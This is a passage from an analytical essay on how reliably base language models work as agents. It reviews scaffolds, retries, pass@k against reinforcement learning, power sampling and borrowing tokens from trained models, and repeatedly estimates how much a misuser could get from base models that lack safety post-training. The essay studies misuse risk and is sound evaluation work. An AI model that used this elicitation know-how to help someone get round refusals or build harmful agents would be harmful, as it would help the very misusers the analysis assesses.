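For most real tasks nobody can say what counts as a step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets around this by measuring length as the time a person would need. He used data from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this chance is the hazard. If it is constant, success falls by half with every further stretch of a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

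S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀, the agent's half-life, is the length of task it completes half the time. This is pⁿ again with minutes in place of steps. The agent in the example has a half-life of 13.5 edits.

The longest task an agent completes with probability *p* is then ln(p)/ln(q) times as long as the longest it completes with probability *q*. For 99% against 50%, the ratio is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less.

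That ratio applies to single attempts. If the agent's chance of success on a particular one-hour task is one half, a user who can restart the task and check the result has a 99.2% chance of succeeding within seven attempts (1 − 0.5⁷ = 0.992). METR's tasks at the time all had automatic scoring, and retrying is most likely to work on tasks of that kind.

Ord offered the model as a rough regularity, and he has since given up its central assumption of a constant hazard. A later reanalysis of METR's data used the Weibull curve S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), in which κ = 1 means a constant hazard and a lower κ means one that falls during the task. The estimates for AI agents clustered around κ = 0.6, and in February 2026 Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably falls. For a given half-life, a falling hazard raises the predicted success rate on tasks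 longer than the half-life and lowers it on shorter ones. With κ = 0.6, the 99% length drops from 1/69 of the half-life to about 1/1,160, or from 52 seconds to three in the earlier example. But METR's own type of curve fits the data about as well and gives a 99% length some twenty times higher than the Weibull does, so Ord calls these lengths "deeply uncertain".

Ord had already raised a more basic objection in a footnote to the first paper. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. Agents fail early on the hard ones, so the long tasks they complete are mostly easy ones, and the average hazard appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't distinguish this effect from a hazard that falls within tasks, however precisely the curves are measured. Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two. Using such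 runs in METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task, and signs that it rises for some of the strongest models. These findings hold only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as a short task, which Zhao's arithmetic experiment shows can be false.

The disagreement matters for misuse because the remedies differ. If failures build up minute by minute, a user can remove them by splitting the task into pieces and checking each one. If long tasks fail because they tend to contain something the agent can't do, splitting them up only shows the user which part that is.

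### When unreliability is cheap to remove

Unreliability takes little extra work to remove when the user can check the work, restart it, and divide it into short steps that each have their own check. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the task takes n/p attempts on average, so even an agent that gets half its steps wrong needs only about 200 attempts for 100 steps. The checks add to the cost, however. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that scoring several candidates at every step of a coding agent's work more than doubled the cost and raised its success rate by less than one percentage point, from 75.5%. That agent was already fairly reliable and its verifier was imperfect, so a weak agent with real tests would have more to gain.

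Someone also has to divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues gave their system the winning strategy, but a person who doesn't know how to do a job often won't know how to divide it. For an unskilled misuser, this may be a bigger obstacle than the price of the retries.

When a job can be checked and restarted only as a whole, the number of runs needed depends almost entirely on the job's length and on small changes in p. Reducing the error rate per step from 5% to 2% cuts the runs needed in the example from 776 to 33. Modest improvements from a better scaffold or a little fine-tuning could therefore help a misuser far more than a larger budget for retries.

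Unreliability is hard to remove when checks are poor or many of the steps are irreversible. A long negotiation with one person has both problems, because no test shows at the tenth message whether it is going well, and the other person remembers every blunder. Retries can improve each draft only as far as somebody can judge its quality. Beyond that, the agent has to make fewer mistakes.

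## Experiments that put base models to work as agents

Few researchers have measured how often a base model succeeds as an agent, and their results depend heavily on how they present the task. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), one of the first attempts, tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without further training. The prompt contained one or two worked examples, which people had written as sequences of thoughts, actions and results, and PaLM continued the pattern on a new task. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, PaLM solved 71% of 134 new games with the best prompt, but at most 45% when the examples left out the thoughts. Another group's agent, trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of chore, solved 37%. In a simulated online shop, PaLM bought a product that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 60% for human experts.

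The results also showed that such an agent was erratic. Its success rate in ALFWorld ranged from 48% to 71% across six prompts built from the same few examples. On questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia, PaLM often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced the success in ALFWorld to how closely the examples resembled the task, and found that even using synonyms in the examples affected performance. Anyone using this method for a harmful task would therefore need a worked example of nearly the same task, so somebody would already have to know how to do it.

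### Five scores of zero

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues ran six base checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified in a standard scaffold. Each model started from the task description, with no earlier steps to continue. Only Qwen3.5-35B solved any tasks, scoring 20.2%. The five that solved none included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose post-trained versions solve about 80% of the same tasks, and the weakest model, Nemotron Nano, whose post-trained version solves 38.8%.

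This looks like strong evidence for a lasting limit. If a model tries each of 500 tasks once and solves none, its average success rate is very unlikely to be above 0.6%. Yu and colleagues go further, writing that base models typically fail such tasks even when given a very large number of attempts at each (a pass@K of zero), but the scores they list are for single attempts.

But their account of getting base models to work in a scaffold suggests that the zeros have little to do with coding skill. For a separate test, in which the models only had to finish a task, they wrote a program that turned each request from the scaffold into a plain transcript, let the base model continue it, and converted the continuation back into an action. One checkpoint wrote prose instead of an action in 48% of its continuations. In more than half of those, it made up a tool's output or the user's next message,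 which is a sensible way to continue a transcript but leaves the scaffold with no action to run.

Small changes to the setup had a large effect on the results. When the program itself wrote the first characters of the action, the share of continuations that the scaffold could read rose from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the project rose from 10% to 27%. A limit of 512 tokens had cut off 95% of continuations in the middle of a command, and doubling the limit raised the readable share from 68% to 80%. Letting the model write a short plan first made the results worse, because it gave the model more transcript to continue instead of acting. Yu and colleagues also saw one model score zero while their servers were overloaded and 34.7% when they ran it again, so a score of zero can reflect the software around a model rather than the model itself.

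### Writing the loop as a log

In the same month, Qin and colleagues published ASAP, their scaffold that presents a task as a terminal log. It has three parts.

The model writes its reasoning under a heading in Markdown, a plain-text format common on programming sites, and puts each command between a pair of XML tags. The scaffold stops the model at the closing tag and adds the command's real output, so the model cannot make it up.

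The three opening steps, taken from an instruction-trained model, show the base model what a step looks like and have it continue work already under way. The scaffold uses the same opening for every base model tested.

The last part deals with two ways a model can get stuck. The scaffold gives a hint when the model repeats commands, and it rejects the model's first attempt to submit before editing any source file, with a line telling it to edit one. The scaffold never makes an edit for the model. If the model submits again without one, the scaffold accepts the empty result and the run ends.

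With these changes and no training, the same Qwen3.5-35B checkpoint solved 34.2% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt with ASAP built on the SWE-agent scaffold, and 39.2% with ASAP built on the OpenHands scaffold. With eight attempts, it solved 56.2% and 61.8%, respectively. Qin and colleagues also varied the format and the number of opening steps on a random sample of 100 tasks, with three runs of each variant.

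| Format | Opening steps from another model | Qwen3.5-35B base, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5 base, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 3 | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown | 3 | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML | 3 | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Markdown and XML | 3 | 33.0% | 42.0% |
| Markdown and XML | 1 | 27.7% | 32.0% |
| Markdown and XML | 0 | 24.0% | 28.0% |

JSON is a strict format for structured data, in which a missing quotation mark or bracket can make the whole entry unreadable. Qwen scored about an eighth as high in JSON as in the mixed format, with the same weights and tasks. A tester who had tried only JSON would have concluded that the model was almost useless as an agent.

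The opening steps are harder to interpret. They come from Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7, which are all instruction-trained, so part of the score is due to a better agent. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps don't reveal the fix, and stopped at three because some longer openings began to include parts of it. But three steps can still show how the project is laid out or open a relevant file, and the experiment doesn't separate that help from the benefit of seeing the format. Using an opening from a different task would separate them, because it could teach only the format. Replacing the openings with a new set from another model changed the scores by no more than three percentage points, so the results don't depend on one particular set.

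Without any borrowed steps, Qwen solved 24% of the sample, close to the 20.2% that Yu and colleagues measured on the full set. The two studies' results for this model are therefore much closer than their headline figures, and the borrowed steps may account for most of the difference. Someone trying to misuse a base model could write three opening steps by hand if they knew the work. A novice would need another model to write them, and that model may refuse if the task is plainly harmful.

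Qin and colleagues didn't test ASAP on the five models that scored zero, so it is still unknown whether it would help those models solve tasks. All six models they tested solved some, with pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified ranging from 4% to 39%. A year earlier, *APTBench* had called it "not feasible" to test base models on whole agent tasks, and used multiple-choice and text-completion questions made from those tasks instead. All eight people behind ASAP had worked on that paper. Qwen3-30B, one of the models they later tested, already existed at the time, and in ASAP it solves 7% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 24% in eight. Even specialists had underestimated what people could get a base model to do, which supports Conjecture's point about weak elicitation.

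### What eight attempts recover

Qin and colleagues ran each model eight times on all 500 tasks, so their results show how much retries add when a test suite can identify a success. The table gives each model's scores in SWE-agent and the pass@8 it would have reached if every task had been equally hard for it.

| Base model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 if all tasks were equally hard | Measured pass@8 | Tasks solved in all eight runs |
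|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 44.6% | 23.0% | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 45.8% | 24.2% | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 75.1% | 41.4% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 86.1% | 46.6% | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 96.5% | 56.2% | 67 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 97.7% | 59.4% | 82 |

With a 34.2% chance of solving every task on each attempt, Qwen3.5-35B would have solved about 96.5% of the 500 tasks at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.658⁸) and only about 0.1 tasks all eight times (500 × 0.342⁸). It actually solved 67 tasks every time, 214 some of the time and 219 never. On the 214, it succeeded in about half of its attempts.

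This kind of erratic agent is therefore quite dependable on some tasks and almost or completely hopeless on others. Retries help with the tasks in between. If Qwen's first attempt at a task fails, the chance that a second succeeds is only 13%, because the failure is evidence that the task is hard. After four failures, the chance that at least one of the next four attempts succeeds is 12%.

Each additional success therefore takes more runs. Attempting every task once takes 2.9 runs per task solved. Retrying the failures once takes 7.7 runs for each additional task solved, and the fifth to eighth attempts take about 30. For a job worth thousands of dollars, 30 runs at a few dollars each are still cheap. The number of runs would matter more to someone who had to check each result by hand.

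Eight attempts also aren't enough to show the highest score Qwen could reach. Doubling the attempts from one to two added 8.6 percentage points to its score, and the next two doublings added 7.3 and 6.1, so the gains are shrinking slowly. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row, so some of the 219 unsolved tasks could probably be solved with more attempts.

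Others may be unsolvable for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected working fixes. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, on which a correct fix may fail however many times a model tries.

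The second problem that OpenAI identified may raise scores rather than lower them. The projects in SWE-bench Verified are public, and their fixes may have been in the models' training data, so a model may sometimes remember a fix instead of working it out. Qin and colleagues checked whether agents had looked up answers online and found signs of this in only 17 of 24,000 runs. Their check couldn't detect memorised fixes, so all these scores may overstate how well base models would do on an unfamiliar job.

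The same pattern appeared outside bug fixing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 26.7% of tasks in one attempt and 44.9% in eight. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research by searching and reading documents, its score rose from 26.3% to 43.0%. If all the tasks in each benchmark had been equally difficult for the model, it would have been expected to solve more than 90% of them in eight attempts.

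With eight attempts, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B scores higher than the 49.4% that Qin and colleagues measured for a single attempt by the post-trained version in SWE-agent, but it does not reach the 69.2% that Yu and colleagues report for the post-trained version. The base version of MiMo-V2.5 solved 59.4% in eight attempts, well below the post-trained version's 74.0% in one. A user could also run the post-trained versions eight times. On these figures, retries recover a good part of what post-training adds, but not all of it.

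These results favour a misuser who can try many targets and keep the easy successes. Someone with a single target can't know in advance whether it is one of the 67 or one of the 219.

### What stays weak

The sources of the remaining failures can be identified from the logs. Qin and colleagues compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified.

| Share of runs in which the model | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
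|---|---|---|---|---|
| solved the task | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| made a valid edit to the source code | 70% | 79% | 62% | 96% |
| ran tests | 86% | 97% | 77% | over 99% |
| submitted its work | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| left the code unchanged | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |
| changed exactly the files that the human fix changed | 45% | 61% | 57% | 72% |

Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the scaffolds differed. ASAP gave the base models an opening and a few hints, so the comparison could understate the difference between the weights. Still, some differences are so large that the scaffold is unlikely to explain all of them.

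Base models usually manage the routine parts of the job. Qwen ran tests in 86% of its runs and edited the source code in 70%. Base models are much worse at recovering after a failed test. Reinforcement learning is a natural remedy because it trains on whole attempts that succeed or fail.

Qwen also often failed to stop after it had fixed the bug. It submitted its work in only 21% of runs but solved the task in 34%, so the evaluation must have counted edits that the model never submitted. This does no harm on a private copy of a program, because the user can run the tests at any point and take the finished work. But an agent that keeps issuing commands on somebody else's network after it has done the job gives defenders more time to notice it, and may undo what it achieved.

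MiMo edited less often than Qwen but more accurately. In a sample of 300 runs each, 63% of MiMo's changes were correct, compared with 44% of Qwen's. Of Qwen's 128 incorrect changes, 44 broke something that had worked before, as did 20 of MiMo's 73. In a stateful task, roughly a quarter to a third of failed changes would therefore leave the environment worse than before.

These differences affect how much skill a helper needs. A person working with MiMo mostly needs to tell it when to stop looking around and start editing, which takes little skill. A person working with Qwen has to recognise when it has changed the wrong part of the code, and someone who can do that could probably fix the bug without the model.

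### Finishing what a stronger agent started

Yu and colleagues also tested how well base models do when another agent has done most of the work. They collected successful attempts by strong post-trained agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. They replayed each attempt and ran the project's tests after the steps that changed code to find the first step that made the tests pass. They then restored the project to its state just before that step and gave it to a base model with the full log. In the prompt, they told the model that the investigation was over and asked for one edit. The model had up to three steps, and they counted a task as solved if at least one of 32 continuations passed the tests.

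The experiment used 98 starting points from SWE-bench Verified and 120 from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that its makers wrote from scratch. The table shows the six models' results beside their scores on whole tasks.

| Model | Base model, whole task, one attempt | Base model, final steps, SWE-bench Verified, 32 attempts | Base model, final steps, DeepSWE, 32 attempts | Post-trained model, whole task, one attempt |
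|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 79.6% | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0.0% | 83.7% | 26.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.2% | 63.3% | 25.0% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0% | 58.2% | 14.2% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0% | 35.7% | 2.5% | 38.8% |

The models that scored zero on whole tasks in SWE-bench Verified could often write the decisive edit once they had the right context, but they couldn't get to that point on their own. Their zeros are therefore not evidence that they can't program.

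The base models had a great deal of help, though. By the decisive step, a strong agent has usually found the relevant code and may already have written part of the fix. The prompt also meant that the base model didn't have to decide when to act. The final-step scores on SWE-bench Verified closely match the post-trained scores, but this is partly a coincidence, since the final-step scores count a success in any of 32 attempts at a fragment and the post-trained scores count single attempts at whole tasks. The rankings are more informative, because the ten base models ranked almost the same on final steps as their post-trained versions did on whole tasks. This fits the view that post-training mostly makes existing abilities usable, although a correlation across ten models can't establish it.

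The ten models averaged 22% on DeepSWE, against 65% on SWE-bench Verified. Harder tasks probably explain some of the difference, and a smaller chance that the answer was in the model's training data may explain more. On unfamiliar work, a base model often fails at the last step, even with 32 attempts and a strong agent's notes.

Someone who wants to misuse a base model gains little from it if a better agent has to prepare its work, unless the better agent will do only the harmless part. A skilled person could do the preparation instead, but would then supply most of the expertise. The experiment is better evidence of the abilities in the model's weights, which further training might bring out, than of what someone working alone could do with the model today.

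### One generation of base models to the next

In the ASAP study, a person would have gained more by waiting for the newest Qwen base model than by running the oldest one eight times. In SWE-agent, the base version of Qwen3-30B, from 2025, solved 7.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 24.2% with eight. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B, from February 2026, solved 34.2% in one attempt. Size doesn't explain the improvement, because Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.9% with less than a third as many weights as Qwen3-30B.

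Better data may explain much of it, but the public record doesn't settle this. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the models, describes the 35B checkpoint as "pre-trained only". Qwen says it also trained the special markers that separate turns in a chat, so that people could fine-tune the model more efficiently. On the page for the 9B version, a developer asked Qwen whether that checkpoint had been trained on any instruction or tool-use data, noting that the model's description gave its training stage as both pre-training and post-training. The thread shows no reply.

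Results from Tencent's own 30-billion-parameter model are easier to interpret, because Qin and colleagues tested nine checkpoints from its pretraining and knew what data went into each stage. The first stage used general text, and the second added questions and answers and instruction data, but no records of agents at work. Over the second stage, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%. At 97%, a run of twenty calls would contain no invalid call about 55% of the time. Yet the model still solved only 10.2% of SWE-bench Verified at the end of that stage, because it had become good at writing actions that the scaffold could run but not much better at choosing them.

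The third stage introduced agent trajectories and lengthened the text the model trained on from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens at a time. The model's score rose to 27.3%, the share of runs that produced a usable change rose from 36% to 64%, and endless repetition became much less common. Two later stages, with more trajectories and still longer texts, added only about three percentage points to the score. Over the final third of stage three, the agent score rose by more than four points while the average score on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and code barely moved, so someone watching only those tests would have missed the improvement.

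Because the trajectories and the longer texts were added at the same time, we can't tell which of them caused the jump. An agent's log easily exceeds 8,000 tokens, and Qin and colleagues had to extend the second-stage model's context beyond its normal length to run it at all. A model that loses track of the start of a log will also lose track of the goal, whatever it has learned about agents.

Singhal and colleagues tested whether agent trajectories help beyond the effect of additional training. They trained two Nemotron models on an additional 100 billion tokens each, using texts of up to 256,000 tokens, and included agent trajectories for only one of them. They measured the results only after fine-tuning both models in the same way. The model trained on trajectories solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, compared with 60.5% for the other. Averaged over six scaffolds, the gap was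 wider, at 59.8% against 49.9%. A model that skipped the additional training averaged 48.1%, so that training helped little without the trajectories. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but an average difference of ten points across six scaffolds is hard to attribute to chance.

Singhal and colleagues also made a comparison that bears on the claim that a pure predictor makes a poor agent. They trained one version of the model to predict everything in the trajectories, including the tools' output, and another to predict only what the agent wrote. After identical fine-tuning, the first version solved 27.5% of SWE-bench Verified and the second solved 37.8%. They suspect that predicting long, noisy output takes capacity away from learning the agent's actions. Ordinary text prediction on the whole log therefore does seem to make a model worse at acting.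 But the fix was a small change to which tokens counted in training, and the model was still a predictor afterwards.

Training a base model on agent data doesn't guarantee that it will be a good agent. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GLM-4.5's midtraining included synthetic agent trajectories. If the published base checkpoint includes that stage, the data did not lift its score above 16% in ASAP with SWE-agent, which is lower than the score of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

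Adding the data to existing weights is also expensive. Su and colleagues at Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B on about 300 billion more tokens before ordinary post-training. Most of those tokens were records of planning, tool use and reasoning that other models had written. Few individuals could pay for that much training, but the rest can download the next base model from a developer that has already included such data. Developers have commercial reasons to include it.

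## Experiments on whether resampling matches reinforcement learning

If a base model fails mostly by chance, a user can make up for missing reinforcement learning by running it more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on problems with a single answer. They compared models' pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark in the study. This result encouraged the view that unreliability only delays misuse, because a user can keep rerunning a base model on problems it is capable of solving until it succeeds.

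In the mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning started from true base models: three sizes of Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the largest Qwen base model solved about nine percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Some trained models led by nearly 30 points with one attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts increased. The prompts contained no worked examples, so the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but with enough attempts they also gave correct ones.

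The programming and image experiments provide less evidence about base models because they started from models that already had some post-training. Yue and colleagues explain that developers usually start from such models because applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model is less stable and less effective on these tasks.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent and adds few new ones. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, so it could plausibly have written them.

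With many attempts, a model may get some answers right by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition that these studies use as a hard test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics problems, and for five of the six AIME problems that the researchers could judge clearly. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the result. Guessing is also much less of a concern in the programming experiments, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

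### What the missing training costs in attempts

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer base models on 120 AIME problems. The table gives the share of problems solved in at least one attempt.

| Attempts per problem | Qwen3-4B base | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B base | Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
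| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 27.3% | 42.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The smaller base model solves slightly more problems in four attempts than its trained version does in one, and slightly more in 16 than the trained version does in four. By 64 attempts, the base model needs about twice as many attempts to match the trained version, and by 256 it needs no more. At small budgets, the larger base model needs somewhat more extra attempts than the smaller one to match its own trained version.

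On these problems, the smaller base model wrote about 3,250 tokens per answer and the trained one about 6,500, so four attempts by the base model take only about twice as many tokens as one by the trained model. Skipping reinforcement learning therefore roughly doubles the running cost on problems like these for someone who can check answers for free.

Resampling can match reinforcement learning only if the base model can solve the problem at all. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem from a range of models. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small base model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. None of the eight models in the older Pythia family solved any, even though the largest has about six times as many weights as Gemma-2B. Brown and colleagues suspect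 that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

This is the clearest example so far of unreliability that no number of retries would fix in practice. But the limit was specific to one model family, and a smaller model with better training data didn't have it.

Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second model. Iyengar examined a mixture of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on mathematics problems. If their failures had been independent, the mixture would have solved five percentage points more than a single model, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Agents also tend to fail on the same tasks. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 26 had not been solved by any of the 175 systems that developers had submitted to its public records.

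### Power sampling

Most of these results rely on the assumption that correct answers can be identified. Power sampling is meant to get better answers from a base model without any check, training or extra data. Karan and Du (2025) proposed it for language models in *Reasoning with Sampling*, on the theory that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's already probable answers more probable. If that is right, a user should be able to get the same effect by sampling differently.

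A language model assigns a probability p(x) to every complete text x. Ordinary sampling draws x with probability p(x). Power sampling draws it with probability proportional to

p(x)^α,

where α is greater than 1. With α = 4, the usual setting, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as likely to come out.

Power sampling differs from the common practice of lowering a model's "temperature", which raises the probability of each next token to a power separately. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. Opening A has one possible continuation, and the complete text has a probability of 40%. Opening B has three, each giving a complete text with a probability of 20%, so B's total probability is 60%. With α = 2, lowering the temperature squares the total for each opening, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so the model chooses B 69% of the time. Power sampling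 squares the probability of each complete text before adding them up, which gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so the model chooses A 57% of the time. Taking account of where each opening leads ought to help with reasoning, since an attractive first step can lead to a dead end.

Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics. The program works as follows:

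1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The program picks a random point in everything written so far, and the model rewrites the text from that point to the end of the block.
3. The program replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]), where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
4. After several rounds of rewriting, the model moves on to the next block.

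The q terms correct for some rewrites being easier to propose than others. Karan and Du report that resampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and beat it on some tasks outside mathematics, including HumanEval's short programming problems. They tested two base models and one small instruction-trained model.

The rewriting takes a lot of computation. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, calculate that the method generates about N·T²/4B tokens while rewriting, where N is the number of rounds per block, T the length of the answer and B the length of a block. With their settings of N = 10, T = 3,072 and B = 192, that is about 123,000 tokens for one answer, or 40 times its length. They made the method up to 12.6 times faster by rewriting only near places where the model was uncertain about the next token. On the model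 they studied most closely, accuracy was as good as before or better. Their tests, like Karan and Du's, used tasks where the model writes one answer and stops.

The method did worse on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base with α = 4 and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, they compared it with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

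| AIME problems | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

Each year has only 30 problems, and greedy decoding solved five and four of them in a single run, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, power sampling gave no consistent gain over a method that takes about a fortieth of the computation, and both scored well below reinforcement learning. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base did worse with power sampling than with greedy decoding in both years.

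Some of the failures occurred because power sampling made these long answers more likely to end in repetition (13.1%, up from 6.7%) or to lack a final answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%). Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text will probably favour loops too. Base-model agents already tend to repeat commands, so power sampling may work poorly in agents, although none of these studies tested it there. A higher token limit might change the AIME results.

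### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that would make the base model perform like the trained one. They ran both models on the same text and used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. Everywhere else, they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and single-attempt accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model alone reached 19.3%, so these tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

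Four per cent amounted to around 250 borrowed tokens per answer, since the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens. Every borrowed token also affected what the base model wrote next. The answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own and about as long as the trained model's.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. Zhang and colleagues then kept that opening and had the base model choose its own most probable token wherever the two models disagreed. This raised accuracy only to 14.7%, well short of 18.4%, so most of the remaining gain came from the specific tokens the trained model chose.

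They could not reduce those choices to a simple rule. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points cut its accuracy to 4.5%. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Success depended on making the right change at the right point, and the program relied on the trained model for that.

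This result partly supports the view that unreliability only delays misuse, because a base model that already writes 96% of a good answer may need only a little training to supply the rest. But the experiment offers almost no help to someone who has only the base model, because the program has to run the trained model at every step, and anyone who has the trained model can use it directly.

One small exception is that with 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, apparently because it kept more of the base model's variety. The lead over the base model could be due to chance, and each attempt required running two models. The "Alright" opening is more useful because anyone can copy it for free now that it has been published, although researchers found it by looking at a trained model's answers.

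### Two kinds of budget for an agent

In these mathematics tests, a model writes its answer without getting any outside information, whereas an agent can look something up, use what it finds in the next search, and revise its conclusions. If an agent has too few turns to do this, giving it more attempts can't make up for the missing turns.

Zhai and colleagues therefore measure agents with two budgets. PASS@(k,T) is pass@k with a limit of *T* rounds of interaction per attempt. Raising *k* shows how much the agent gains from more chances to succeed by luck, and raising *T* shows what it can do with more information. If the trained agent's lead disappears as *k* grows, training mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. If it persists, training may have added an ability that retries can't easily replace.

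Zhai and colleagues applied this to 100 questions that each required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. The agent searched a collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained what it needed. Reinforcement learning used 200 other questions and rewarded only correct final answers. With one attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the starting model, at 33.5% against 36.3%. With 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the trained agent solved 81 questions and the starting model 77. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

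The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model didn't, and failed one that the starting model solved. If training made no difference and each of those six questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. In a control test without tools, each model solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems, including three that the other missed, so a few such differences are normal even when training has no overall effect.

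Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't answer a question, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 50% chance of failing 64 times in a row. The starting model may therefore have needed only more attempts to solve the five questions that only the trained agent solved.

The "base" model in this experiment was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The result therefore concerns what reinforcement learning adds to a post-trained agent. The difference between a true base model and its trained version might be larger or smaller.

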